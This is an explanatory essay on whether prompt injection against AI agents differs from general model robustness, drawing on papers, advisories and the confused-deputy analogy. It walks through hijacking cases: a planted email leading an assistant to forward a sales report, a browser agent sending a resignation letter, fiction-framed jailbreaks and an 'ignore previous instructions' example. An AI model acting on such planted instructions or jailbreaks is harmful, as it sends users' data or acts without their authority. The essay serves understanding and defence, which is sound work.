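# Adversarial text attacks on AI agents: are they a separate risk from general model robustness?

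## How text can make an agent act without permission

An adversarial text attack on an AI agent is text that gets the agent to do something that no one with the authority to instruct it has requested. The text may be in an email, a web page or a shared document, and its author may never use the agent. Language models (programs that generate text a small piece at a time) once only answered questions, but these attacks matter more now that companies have connected the models to mailboxes, browsers, payment systems and command lines. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this change as a move from harmful output to harmful action, because a model with tools may open files, run code or make a payment before any human reviewer steps in.

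### The path from text to action

In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) defines an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool is any program the model can request through a tool call, such as a mail search or a web browser. The model produces only text, so it makes a tool call by writing a structured request that names the tool and fills in its inputs. The software around the model, called the harness, carries out the request and returns the result as text. The model then generates again with that result as part of its input. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) divides each turn of the loop into a thought, an action and an observation. The loop runs until the agent completes the task or meets another stopping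 condition.

At each step, the model works from its context window, the text it can take into account at once. An agent's context window combines text from several sources: standing instructions from the company that built the application, the user's request, descriptions of the tools, the model's own earlier steps, and the tools' output. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how the company wants its models to behave, gives each message a role (system, developer, user, assistant or tool). The application sets the role, so the sender of an email cannot relabel it as a request from the user.

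These labels don't fully separate instructions from data. Hofer and colleagues explain that software flattens a conversation into a single sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) before the model processes it, and only special markers show where the user's request stops and a retrieved email starts. The model processes all the tokens through the same mechanism. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), traces many security weaknesses of language-model applications to this lack of separate channels for data and instructions. It compares the flaw to the one behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text entered as data runs as a database command. Zhang and colleagues note that when instructions in the context window conflict, the model resolves the conflict through behavior learned in training, which no hard constraint enforces.

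### The forwarded report

Suppose a sales manager uses an email assistant that her company bought. The vendor's standing instructions tell the model to help the account holder with her mail. They also list three tools, for searching the mailbox, opening a message and sending mail. When the manager asks for a summary of her unread messages, the model generates a tool call to fetch them, the harness runs it, and the text of nine messages enters the context window.

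Eight of the nine messages are ordinary. The ninth comes from a stranger and reads like the follow-up to a meeting, except that in one sentence the stranger asks whatever assistant handles the mailbox to forward the quarterly sales report to an outside address. The model generates a tool call to search for the report, then another to send it to that address. The harness checks that the request is well formed and that the account may send mail. Both checks pass, and the report goes out. The model then summarizes the nine messages for the manager, who reads the summary and has no particular reason to look in her sent folder.

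The story is invented, but it closely resembles published examples. *AttriGuard* (2026), which proposes a defence, uses the running example of an email assistant that should summarise the day's unread mail but instead sends the user's passport number to a stranger. In one test from *LivePI* (2026), a benchmark for such attacks, the user asks an agent called OpenClaw to check the five latest emails and reply, and the body of the attacker's email enters the context as a tool result. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a case that the company's own automated attacker discovered. A user asked the Atlas browser agent to write an out-of-office reply. While working on this, the agent came across a planted email and sent the user's chief executive a letter of resignation. It never wrote the out-of-office reply.

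In the manager's case the texts in the context window had different authors, and OpenAI's ranking of authority treats them very differently:

| Text in the context window | Author | Authority to direct the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions | The vendor | Yes, within the rules of the model's maker |
| Request for a summary | The manager | Yes, within the vendor's instructions |
| Eight ordinary messages | Colleagues and customers | None by default |
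| Ninth message | A stranger | None |
| Earlier tool calls | The model | None |

A sender cannot gain authority over an agent by claiming it in a message, but the agent may still act on the claim. In 2025, outside researchers reported to OpenAI an attack email that falsely told the recipient's assistant that it had full authorisation to retrieve employee profiles and submit the details elsewhere. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the attack worked in half of the tests with one particular user request.

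A user can also give authority to text that would otherwise have none, which complicates the table. Someone who asks a coding assistant to add a feature normally expects it to follow the project's README file, even though that file reaches the model as tool output. OpenAI treats this as implicit delegation. Another test in *LivePI* exploits this kind of delegation by having the user tell the agent to complete the items in a to-do file that contains the planted instructions. Had the manager told her assistant to do whatever her messages asked, the stranger's sentence would have had some claim to be followed. She would hardly have meant to give away the sales report, though, and under the *Model Spec*, the model should check with the user when an instruction might be intended but could have serious side effects. OpenAI also advises people who use Atlas to avoid requests as broad as "review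 my emails and take whatever action is needed". Because the authority of a sentence in an email can depend on what somebody else has said, a filter that inspects only the email cannot determine whether the sentence has any.

The model's error came before the harm. Nothing had gone wrong when the ninth message entered the context window, and a good summary would have mentioned its odd request. The model erred when it generated the call to send the report, but that call was only text until the harness executed it. The harness had checked whether the account could send mail, but not whether anyone entitled to do so had asked for this email. Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy. OpenAI says that Atlas asks for confirmation before certain consequential steps, including sending an email. If the manager had seen and read a prompt like that, she would have needed only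 one click to stop the email.

Removing the send tool would also have worked. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that "an agent that cannot send email cannot be hijacked into sending email." OpenAI describes the same dependence in terms borrowed from security engineering. An attacker needs a source, which is a way to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. In this case, the inbox was the source and the send tool was the sink. An agent tends to have many of both, and a single task may bring in dozens of tool outputs, any of which an attacker could have written.

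### Neighbouring failures

Small changes to the story produce other failures, most of which researchers discuss as robustness problems. General model robustness is how well a model keeps behaving correctly when its inputs vary, whether by chance or because an attacker changed them.

Suppose no stranger is involved. The manager asks for "the gist of what came in" when she would usually ask for a summary, and the assistant skips half the messages. This is ordinary brittleness to rewording, because the assistant did worse on a request with the same meaning and nobody intended that.

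Suppose a fraudster adjusts the wording of a fake invoice until the assistant files it as urgent business instead of spam. The invoice is an adversarial example, an input that an attacker has altered to make the model err without changing the correct answer. One case in the *Model Spec* is both an adversarial example and a prompt injection. A spam classifier receives a comment that advertises a cryptocurrency and includes a note telling any language model reading it that the comment is not spam. The comment is an adversarial example because the correct label is still "spam", and a prompt injection because someone with no authority over the model is using the note to try to steer it.

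In a jailbreak, the attacker is usually the user. Suppose a manager asks her AI assistant for an email that impersonates a bank, and it refuses. She then recasts the request as a scene from a novel until the assistant complies. She is generally entitled to instruct her assistant, but here she has bypassed the safety training that should have made it refuse this request.

Direct prompt injection also comes from the person using the system, but it tries to override an instruction that has higher priority than the user's. For example, the manager might type something designed to make the model disregard the vendor's instructions against sending attachments outside the company. OpenAI's example is a customer who tells a car dealer's sales assistant to ignore its previous instructions and sell a car for a dollar.

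The forwarded report is a case of indirect prompt injection, in which a third party plants instructions in content that the agent reads. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) points out that the attacker needs no contact with the agent while it works, because the agent fetches the planted text itself during a legitimate task. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), calls such attacks on agents "agent hijacking" and classes them as a type of indirect prompt injection.

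Writers do not use these terms consistently. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* uses "prompt injection" only for attacks by third parties, which excludes the direct kind. NIST counts a jailbreak as one kind of direct prompting attack, while Hofer and colleagues separate jailbreaking from prompt injection by the attacker's goal, which is prohibited content for jailbreaking and control over the system's behaviour for prompt injection. A single attack can also involve both, so anyone reading a figure for "prompt injection" has to check which of these the testers measured.

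### Typical inputs and hostile ones

The debate also involves a distinction between average-case robustness, which is how often a model behaves correctly on the inputs it normally receives, and worst-case robustness, which is how it behaves on the most damaging input someone could find. An email assistant that handles 999 out of 1,000 inboxes correctly does well on average, but that offers little protection if a stranger can work out which message caused the one failure and send it to everyone.

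Early experiments by CAISI showed how much an attack's success rate can depend on the effort put into developing it. The experiments tested agents running the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They used AgentDojo, a framework from ETH Zurich that places an agent in a simulated workplace, gives it a legitimate task, and plants a malicious one in the data it will read. The strongest existing attack succeeded in 11% of scenarios. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks specifically for the same model, using one set of user tasks, and tested them on tasks they had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded in 81% of scenarios.

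Repeating an attack also made it more likely to succeed, because a model's output varies from run to run. Across five malicious tasks, CAISI's average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt at each attack to 80% with 25. These averages give equal weight to sending a stranger an innocuous email and to downloading and running a malicious program, even though the stakes differ greatly.

The model in those tests is long out of date, so the percentages are no guide to current agents. Hofer and colleagues found the later GPT-5 far more robust than two small open-weight models, though one of their automated methods still succeeded against it. The CAISI experiment still shows why worst cases are hard to measure. Even the 81% is an average over scenarios under a better attack, and a still better attack might have pushed it higher. Testers can show that the worst case is at least as bad as what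 they found, but a low score may only mean that they stopped looking too soon. This is as much a problem for adversarial examples and jailbreaks as for planted emails.

The assistant's forwarding of the sales report can be classified in three ways. The first treats it as a general robustness failure, in which a model is fragile under hostile input. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) leans towards this view, because it traces disallowed requests and prompt injections to the same root cause, a model that may follow the wrong instruction. The second treats it as a separate failure, which *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* calls an "authority mismatch", because the assistant followed a stranger's text although the stranger had no authority to direct it. The third defines the category by the unauthorised action itself, so it includes any report forwarded without permission,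 whether the cause was a planted email, a jailbreak or a misreading of the manager's request.

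## The view that it is one robustness problem

The forwarded sales report looks familiar to people who work on adversarial machine learning. A learned system behaves well on ordinary input, and an attacker searches for input that makes it misbehave. Researchers had seen this happen to spam filters and image classifiers long before anyone connected a language model to a mailbox.

### From altered images to planted emails

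*Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) traces the field back to attacks on simple models, including work from 2004 on getting spam past a filter. The best-known results came about ten years later, when researchers made a classifier name the wrong object by changing an image too slightly for a person to notice.

Image attacks suited mathematical study because researchers could agree on the rules. The attacker could change each pixel by no more than a small fixed amount, such as 8/255 of its range, and succeeded if the model mislabeled the image. With access to the model, an attacker could also calculate which changes would increase its error most.

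The main defence was adversarial training, which means training a model on attacks so that it learns to resist them. Ordinary training looks for the model *f* with the lowest average error. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, give the adversarial version, which in slightly expanded notation is:

min over *f* of E [ max over *t* in *T* of *L*( *f*(*t*(*x*)), *y* ) ]

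Here *x* is an input, *y* is its correct answer, *L* measures how wrong the model's output is, and E is the average over the data. *T* is the set of changes an attacker can make without altering the correct answer. The attacker picks the most damaging change in *T* (the inner maximum), and the developer adjusts the model to do as well as possible against that choice (the outer minimum).

Adversarial training helped, but it did not solve even this simple version of the problem. One of the strongest classifiers that Zaremba and colleagues cite, a 2024 model trained on about five billion examples, labelled 83.9% of ordinary test photographs correctly, but only 71% when an attacker could change each pixel value by up to 4/255 of its range. Nicholas Carlini, a leading researcher in the field, said in a talk that year that "we wrote over 9,000 papers in ten years and got nowhere."

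Researchers carried these ideas over to language models. *Early Approaches to Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Prompt Injection Defense* (2025), which reports experiments from 2022 on GPT-3 and similar models, proposed training on attacks as a defence. In *Tensor Trust* (2023), Toyer, Watkins and colleagues collected more than 126,000 prompt injections from players of an online game and called them adversarial examples. The models in both studies are long obsolete, but researchers still use this vocabulary.

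Image attacks now target agents too. *MIP against Agent* (2025) describes malicious image patches that hijack agents operating a computer. It also cites earlier work in which an adversarial input made a model issue a malicious call to other software, for example to email sensitive data to the attacker. An attacker can therefore try to make an agent send such an email either by altering an image or by planting a sentence in text the agent reads.

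### The argument for a single category

An agent chooses its tool calls using a model that developers have fitted to data. The model turns the text in its context window into probabilities for what comes next. A tool call is one possible output, much as "cat" is one possible output of an image classifier.

*AgentVisor* (2026), which proposes a defence, models an agent as a function that takes in the system's instructions, the user's request *u* and outside content *c*, and produces a tool call. In a direct prompt injection, the attacker adds malicious text δ to the user's request (*u* ⊕ δ), and in an indirect one, to the outside content (*c* ⊕ δ). The two attacks differ only in which input the attacker changes. The function is the same, and so is the attacker's goal of an unauthorised tool call.

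An adversarial example must leave the correct answer unchanged, and a planted email usually does. For example, the stranger's sentence did not make it correct to send the sales report. In the notation above, adding that sentence is one of the changes in *T*.

*RAISED* (2026), another proposed defence, aims for "invariance to the injection". It compares a clean context with the same context after an attacker has inserted a string into a tool result. The defended model should be insensitive to that string but can still use the rest of the tool result. This is close to what researchers wanted from image classifiers, except that the attacker inserts text instead of altering pixels.

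The attacker still has to find a string that works. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) describe one general procedure for both jailbreaks and prompt injections, in which the attacker repeatedly tries candidate prompts, scores the results and improves the prompts. They ran it with gradient calculations, reinforcement learning, evolutionary search and human testers, and broke most of the twelve defences they studied. *Claudini* (2026) reports that attack algorithms developed on the unrelated task of making models output random strings also worked for prompt injection against a model trained to resist it.

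The search for a successful attack is longer when the target is an agent. OpenAI chose reinforcement learning for the automated attacker it uses against Atlas, its browser agent, partly because a task such as a bank transaction takes many steps and the attack's success or failure is clear only late in the process. On the view that there is one robustness problem, attacking an agent is a harder instance of the same search.

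The parallel with images is weaker here. Simple programs found better attacks on image classifiers than people could, whereas Nasr and colleagues say that expert humans routinely outperform automated attacks on language models. Rando and colleagues say automated attacks on text are difficult partly because text is made of discrete units, which makes it hard to improve an attack in small steps. But this difference between text and images applies to jailbreaks as much as to planted emails, so it is no reason to put planted emails in a separate category.

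Developers also use the same remedy for prompt injections and jailbreaks. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) treat them as two classes of attack on adversarial robustness and train one attacking model to produce both. This is limited evidence that the two are one problem, because a model trained on both kinds of attack might learn a separate defense against each. A better test would be whether a defense aimed at neither kind helps with both.

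Zaremba and colleagues ran a test of this sort. They gave OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, early models that reason before answering, more or less computation for their reasoning. They did no adversarial training for the tasks and, outside the image tests, gave the models no special defensive prompts. The tasks included:

- **Web pages:** the model answered a factual question using a page that contained the answer, along with planted instructions to output the word "COMPROMISED".
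- **Rule following:** an attacker who could write any prompt tried to make the model break an unambiguous rule.
- **Misuse requests:** an automated attacker reworded requests for illicit help until the model complied.
- **Images:** the model had to classify pictures that were naturally misleading or that an attacker had altered.

More reasoning generally made attacks less successful, and on many tasks their success rate fell towards zero. The important exception was the automated attack on misuse requests, where the attacker often found a wording under which answering was not clearly against policy. Extra reasoning did not close such loopholes.

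That exception fits the single-category view fairly well. Extra reasoning helped against instructions planted in a web page and against a user trying to break a clear rule, but it failed where the rule was vague. The results therefore depended much more on how clear the correct answer was than on who wrote the attack. The web-page test is clearly limited, though, because it involved printing a word, which is very different from sending an email.

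*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025) found similar improvements against prompt injection in smaller open models, but it also found that more reasoning reduced robustness when attackers could read the reasoning. Neither study covers current models or shows that more reasoning makes an agent safe. Still, a general measure helped against several kinds of attack, as one would expect if the attacks exploit a common weakness.

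If the function, the search and the remedy are all shared, a new category seems to duplicate an old one. It may also do harm, because people who think a problem is new are less likely to look up old mistakes. Nasr and colleagues call jailbreaks and prompt injections "instances of the exact same adversarial machine learning problems" that researchers had studied for a decade, and complain that researchers forgot what they had learned. Work on images had shown that a defence can look strong against a fixed list of attacks and fail once an attacker adapts to it, yet many later studies tested defences for language models on fixed lists.

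### What counts as the worst case

Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, a doctoral thesis, takes the robustness definition furthest. For an input *x*, it defines the set of inputs that an attacker can reach as:

B(*x*) = { *x*′ : *d*(*x*, *x*′) ≤ ε }

The function *d* measures how far the altered input *x*′ is from the original, and ε is the attacker's budget. Distance could mean the number of words added, removed or replaced, or the change in meaning as another model measures it. Vulnerability is then:

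V = E [ max over *x*′ in B(*x*) of P(bad output given *x*′) ]

For each of many ordinary inputs, one finds the allowed change that makes a bad output most likely, then averages the resulting probabilities. Under this heading the thesis lists jailbreaks, prompt injections and the hijacking of an agent's tools, among other attacks. It describes an attack on an agent through an outside channel as "a special case of an adversarial input perturbation".

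The weak point of this view is the budget, which limits how far an attack can change the input. Maloyan suggests a typical budget of one to ten edits when distance is measured in single-token insertions, deletions and substitutions. A sentence asking the assistant to forward the quarterly report to an outside address would probably exceed that. Maloyan acknowledges that injections need not be small, because they exploit a model's ability to follow instructions. The thesis proves that robustness to small changes limits vulnerability, but only to attacks within the budget. For prompt injections and jailbreaks, it offers an empirical relationship as a hypothesis. It also says that attacks on agents with tools "form a separate class", which seems inconsistent with calling them a special case.

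Defenders of a single category can answer that small changes were never essential to adversarial robustness. Rando and colleagues explain that researchers limited the size of image changes as a stand-in for keeping the picture recognisably the same. Without some limit, an attacker could replace a cat with a dog and claim success when the label changed. For a planted email, the natural limit is where the attacker can write. The attacker in *RAISED* controls text inside tool results but cannot change the user's request or the system's instructions. The text inside those results can be any length.

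This answer preserves the definition but makes *T* enormous. Zaremba and colleagues say that adversarial training requires knowing which changes an attacker may use, and that developers of language models cannot list these changes in advance. They compare the result to whack-a-mole, in which developers train against known attacks and attackers find others.

The robustness definition also leaves open who decides what the correct answer is, since a user can authorise an agent to follow instructions in her emails. Zaremba and colleagues separate writing the rules from applying them, and their experiments concern applying them. They list telling instructions from data and recognising instructions of different rank as conditions that their work does not address. A robustness definition can therefore cover the sales report only after someone has decided whose instructions count.

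### Who describes the problem this way

OpenAI's public statements often place prompt injection in this tradition. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), OpenAI's summary of the reasoning experiments, begins with the altered images of 2014 and says the weakness has become more urgent now that models browse the web and act for their users. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* says that training models to resist these attacks is hard because adversarial robustness is "a long-standing challenge for machine learning and AI". It also calls prompt injection a type of social engineering, a comparison more to do with deception than with fragile classifiers.

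Other writers group prompt injection with robustness problems but give it a different cause. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of how agents fail, covers prompt injection under "Safety and Robustness" but concludes that the problem is architectural. *A2AS* (Neelou, Novikov and colleagues, 2025), a proposed security framework for agents, lists adversarial examples and prompt injections together as intrinsic weaknesses of neural networks, which supports treating them as a single category. However, it traces adversarial examples to the boundaries that a network draws between classes, and prompt injections to the mixing of trusted and untrusted text in one context window.

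The papers that support this view are also not fully independent of each other. For example, Carlini and Florian Tramèr co-wrote both *Position* and *The Attacker Moves Second*.

### Do worse consequences make it a different problem?

An agent tricked into forwarding a sales report can lose a company a customer or get it sued, while a mislabeled photograph is usually just a nuisance. Nasr and colleagues note that jailbreaks usually concern content that is harmful to the public, whereas prompt injections aim to harm particular users, for instance by leaking their data or deleting their files. These differences in harm seem to make attacks on agents a different sort of problem.

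People who hold this view reply that the consequences depend on what the model is connected to. A classifier that misreads a stop sign makes the same error in a photo album as in a car, but in the car it may kill someone. Zaremba and colleagues draw a similar comparison between self-driving cars and agents that send email or upload code. OpenAI says that the risks of prompt injection increase as AI systems gain access to more sensitive data and take on longer tasks. Access and task length are features of deployment, and they can change without any change to the model.

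If the manager's assistant had had no send tool, it might still have searched her mailbox for the sales report because a stranger asked it to. It would have made the same mistake without causing any harm. A user who jailbreaks an agent with tools can also make it take harmful actions, so such actions do not distinguish injections from jailbreaks.

This reply is right that severity is a poor guide to what kind of error a model has made. Engineers regularly find that a trivial failure and a disastrous one have the same cause. But a company still has good reason to treat the disastrous one differently, by fixing it first or by keeping the model away from the payment system.

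### What the view predicts

If attacks on agents are one more case of adversarial robustness, models that resist jailbreaks well should also tend to resist planted instructions. Resistance to the two need not match closely, because adversarial training protects best against the kinds of attack it covers. But if models repeatedly ranked near the top on tests of one attack and near the bottom on tests of the other, it would be hard to argue that the two tests measure the same property.

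If the single-category view is right, training should do what it did for image classifiers, making both kinds of attack less successful on average but leaving failures that a determined attacker can still find. Rando and colleagues make this distinction for language models generally, allowing that average-case security may be improving but saying that worst-case security has barely changed. The view would be hard to defend if training eliminated one kind of attack, even against attackers who adapt, and left the other almost as effective as before.

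On this view, a small change to a successful attack should often make it fail, because a fragile model goes wrong on particular inputs. An agent that obeyed a stranger's plain request however it was phrased would be reliably following a bad rule, which is not fragility. Rando and colleagues report that most prompt injections at the time of their paper were handwritten instructions and that these often worked. The prediction could therefore well be false, which would count against the view.

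Finally, if the problem is robustness, giving the model reliable information about who wrote each passage should prevent only some of the failures. The model could correctly classify an email as coming from a stranger with no authority over it and still send the report because of how the email was worded. If the information about authorship eliminated most of the failures, its earlier absence would explain them better than a lack of robustness would.

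## The view that it is a separate failure of authority

The rival view starts from how developers build applications on top of models. In September 2022, Riley Goodside showed that GPT-3, when asked to translate a sentence into French, would instead follow an order in the sentence to write something else. It did so even after Goodside added a warning that the text might contain directions meant to trick it. A day later, Willison (2022) named the attack "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*.

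The name "prompt injection" refers to SQL injection, an attack on websites that build database commands by joining fixed text to whatever a visitor types. Willison pointed out that developers were building on GPT-3 in the same way, by adding a stranger's text to the end of an instruction.

### Trusted and untrusted text

Other people soon began using "prompt injection" for jailbreaks. Willison objected in March 2024, in a post from his series *Prompt injection* (2025). He defined jailbreaking as an attempt to subvert the safety filters built into a model, and prompt injection as an attack on an application that joins untrusted text to its developer's trusted prompt. "If there's no concatenation of trusted and untrusted strings," he wrote, "it's not prompt injection." On this definition, a person using a bare model can jailbreak it but cannot perform prompt injection, because the context window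 contains nobody else's instructions.

In Willison's main example, which is close to the manager's case, a stranger's email asks an assistant to forward the latest sales figures. Willison warned that a filter trained on jailbreaks might block a request for a napalm recipe disguised as a grandmother's bedtime story, yet let the request for sales figures through. Asking for sales figures is not forbidden in general, and this request is wrong only because of who sent it.

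He conceded that the two attacks overlap. Developers often write safety rules into their own prompts, so an injection that overrides the prompt can also jailbreak the application. Strings that researchers found while attacking safety training can also break defences against injection, especially defences that use another model as a detector. This second overlap is evidence for treating the two attacks as a single category.

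Injections can also happen without an attacker, as Willison found in 2024. Someone had built a demonstration chatbot that answered questions from the documentation for one of his programs. When a user asked about the meaning of life, the chatbot replied as a witty gerbil, because its search step had retrieved a passage from the release notes with a sample command telling a model to pretend to be one. An OpenAI employee said that one of the company's audio models, when told to read aloud "What is the capital of Italy", would often answer "Rome". Both models acted on ordinary text that they should only have read, although nobody had searched for wording that would fool them.

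### The compiler with two sources of authority

The idea of a program misusing borrowed authority is much older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" about a compiler (a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run) at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers.

Users could tell the compiler where to write its debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics in a file in a system directory, so the operators gave it permission to write anywhere in that directory, which also held the company's billing records. One user named the billing file as the place for debugging output. The operating system checked that the compiler could write to that directory and let it overwrite the billing records.

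Hardy could not find a faulty line of code. The code that wrote the debugging output had been correct until the operators gave the compiler its extra permission. Checking for the billing file's name would not have been enough, because the directory held other sensitive files, and some users might legitimately want to write there. Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user and the operators, and "no way to keep them apart".

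The email assistant is in much the same position. The instruction came from the stranger and the permission from the manager's account, and the harness, like Tymshare's operating system, checked only the permission. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) summarises the failure as "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey, describes an agent as a deputy that uses privileges on its user's behalf.

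Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and grants the right to write to it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the debugging file, and the operators would give it one for the statistics file. A user with no capability for the billing file could not give the compiler one. In an email version, the assistant could write only to addresses that the manager had supplied for the task, so if the manager asked only for a summary, it would have no address to write to.

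The comparison is incomplete, though, because Hardy's compiler used a file name as data, as its programmers intended, while the assistant received a sentence as data and acted on it as an instruction. In the manager's case, the model and the harness each made an error, and Hardy's story explains only the harness's. Someone who believes in a single category can accept everything Hardy wrote and still call the model's error a lack of robustness.

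In *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, Siu, He and colleagues (2026) use "confused deputy" more narrowly, only for cases where a legitimate user gets an agent to fetch something the user isn't allowed to see, such as other employees' salaries. This is closer to what happened at Tymshare, where the culprit was also a legitimate user.

### Why the SQL fix does not carry over

Databases have a dependable defence against injection called the parameterised query. The program sends the database a command with a blank in it and sends the visitor's text separately, so the database never interprets that text as part of the command.

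Willison hoped in 2022 for something similar in language models, with one input for instructions and another for data. Niel Thiart pointed out that one OpenAI model already had two such inputs, but attacks placed in the data input still worked. Four days after naming the attack, Willison wrote in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* (2022) that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had "no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection". By April 2023 he thought separate inputs would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build on the models of the time.

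Older systems also mixed data with instructions. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) traces one cause of software vulnerabilities to computers that store code and data in the same memory. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* compares language models to the old telephone network, which mixed data with commands. Engineers eventually separated the two in the telephone network, but separating them in a language model is much harder because people use it precisely so that the text they give it will change what it does.

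The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has centred its advice on this difference. In 2023 it suggested that prompt injection might be the "SQL injection of the future", according to Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025). In December 2025 the agency published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, in which David C, its technical director for platforms research, warned that the comparison was dangerous.

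David C agrees that prompt injection looks like SQL injection. If a job applicant's CV contains a hidden instruction to approve the application, and a recruiter's model follows it, the model has treated data as an instruction. But the fix for SQL injection works because a database already processes commands and data differently, so engineers only have to enforce the difference. A language model predicts the next token from all the text so far. Detecting attacks, marking passages as data and training a model to prioritize some instructions over others are all attempts to "overlay" a distinction that the technology lacks.

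He therefore recommends thinking of a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he argues that they can only make attacks on a language model less likely and less harmful. He says they should design systems on the assumption that a successful attacker could do anything the model's tools allow. If an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, the task may not suit a language model. The agency has kept to this approach. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in August that the agency was urging sandboxing, oversight and tight access controls for agents.

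David C also expects a wave of breaches like those caused by SQL injection if developers add language models to most applications without planning for prompt injection. SQL injection peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on SQL and few had protected themselves. It took a decade of breaches to bring safer defaults.

The next-token argument is a weaker case for a separate category than it first appears. It shows that nothing guarantees a model will separate instructions from data, but not how often a well-trained model will confuse them. People also read both orders and junk mail by sight, and most can tell which to follow. The argument also applies to jailbreaks, since a model is still predicting the next token when it refuses a request. If the lack of an internal boundary were the only reason for a separate category, jailbreaks would belong in it along with planted emails.

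Injection is distinct because the boundary between trusted and untrusted text exists outside the model. The harness can record which text came from the mailbox and which from the manager, even if the model fails to distinguish them. A record of this kind would not show whether an answer about chemistry is dangerous. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) therefore treats prompt injection as a way around authorisation, and recommends asking what authority untrusted content can cause an agent to use. It also warns that limiting authority without studying how untrusted text influences the model addresses only part of the cause.

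Not all security agencies describe the problem this way. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) lists prompt injection among the weaknesses that agents inherit from language models. Its example is a phishing email that gets a mailbox agent to download malware.

### How a planted email differs from a jailbreak

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker. Zhang, Su and colleagues instead design defences for agents on the assumption that the user's requests are benign and the attacker controls outside tools or services. For example, the results of a flight search might contain an order to make a $500 payment. A company can ban customers who attempt jailbreaks, but banning a manager who only asked an agent for a summary would not stop the attacker.

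The victim also differs, since a jailbreak defeats the policy of the company that made the model, whereas a planted email works against the user. Even someone who wants a model that refuses nothing needs it to ignore strangers who ask for their password reset emails, though Willison notes that people sometimes dismiss prompt injection because they dislike safety filters and want uncensored models. A person can sensibly want resistance to prompt injection without resistance to jailbreaks, so it is hard to treat the two as a single property.

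The property that fails is control over who may give orders. Siu and colleagues give the example of an instruction to delete a particular file. It can be a routine cleanup or an attack, with identical wording, depending on who gave it and what the user wanted done. Their definition of indirect prompt injection has two conditions, which in simplified notation are:

*s* ∉ *S* and *H*(*a*, *o*) = 0

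Here *s* is a source of the instructions that the agent followed, and *S* is the set of authenticated sources, such as the logged-in user. *H*(*a*, *o*) is 1 if the action *a* serves the user's objective *o*, and 0 otherwise. A recipe site is not an authenticated source, but its instruction to bake at 350°F serves a user who asked for help with the recipe, so following it is fine. An email that gets a summarising agent to send out all the customer data meets both conditions, because the email is not an authenticated source and sending the data does not serve the user's objective.

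Another of their examples shows a problem with the definition. An assistant ordering ingredients for dinner finds text on a recipe site telling it to use a particular payment card, and it does so. Siu and colleagues call this a violation because only the user should choose the card, even though the purchase serves the user's objective. But their general formula for a secure action allows an unauthenticated source whenever the action serves the objective, which every secure action must do anyway. As written, the formula never rules out an action because of its source alone.

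If the source of an instruction never determines whether following it is an error, the source can't define the failure. The error would then be doing something the user had not asked for, which fits the robustness definition quite well. The payment card example suggests a better rule, under which some choices belong to the user even when a stranger's choice would also complete the task. The authority view needs a rule like this, and someone has to specify which choices it covers.

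Each step of a planted request may also look harmless. Searching for a sales report is routine, and so is emailing it to someone outside the company. Innocent wording is common in injections but does not define them, because jailbreaks can look innocent too. In June 2026 the US government restricted access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 over a jailbreak. According to Katie Moussouris, a security expert who saw the government's report, the model had refused to review insecure code for security issues but agreed when asked to "fix this code" (Willison, 2026, *16 posts tagged “jailbreaking”*).

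### When the attacker is the user

Direct prompt injection fits poorly in a category defined by the presence of a third party, because the attacker is the user, as in a jailbreak.

Willison's definition covers this case, because the developer's prompt is the trusted text and the user's message is the untrusted text joined to it. The translation attack that gave prompt injection its name worked the same way, through text submitted to an application. Both count as prompt injection because one party's text overrides the instructions of another party with more authority.

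Siu and colleagues separate direct injection from jailbreaking by asking whether the request could be acceptable if someone else made it. In their example, a customer tells a service agent to ignore its instructions and explain the company's pricing algorithm. An internal auditor might legitimately make the same request, but instructions for turning anthrax into a weapon are off limits even to an authenticated researcher.

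This test is useful, though it does not classify every case. A model might reasonably discuss lethal drug doses with a pharmacist but not with an anonymous teenager, so refusals can also depend on who is asking. The reply also has a drawback. If the category includes direct injection, the attacker need not be a third party and the victim may be the company that built the application, so all that unites the cases is a violation of the rule about who may give orders.

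### Training a model to rank its instructions

A more serious objection is that developers can train models to prioritize some sources' instructions over others. If a model can learn this the same way it learns to refuse dangerous requests, deciding whose instructions to follow looks like another learned behavior that usually works but fails on a few inputs.

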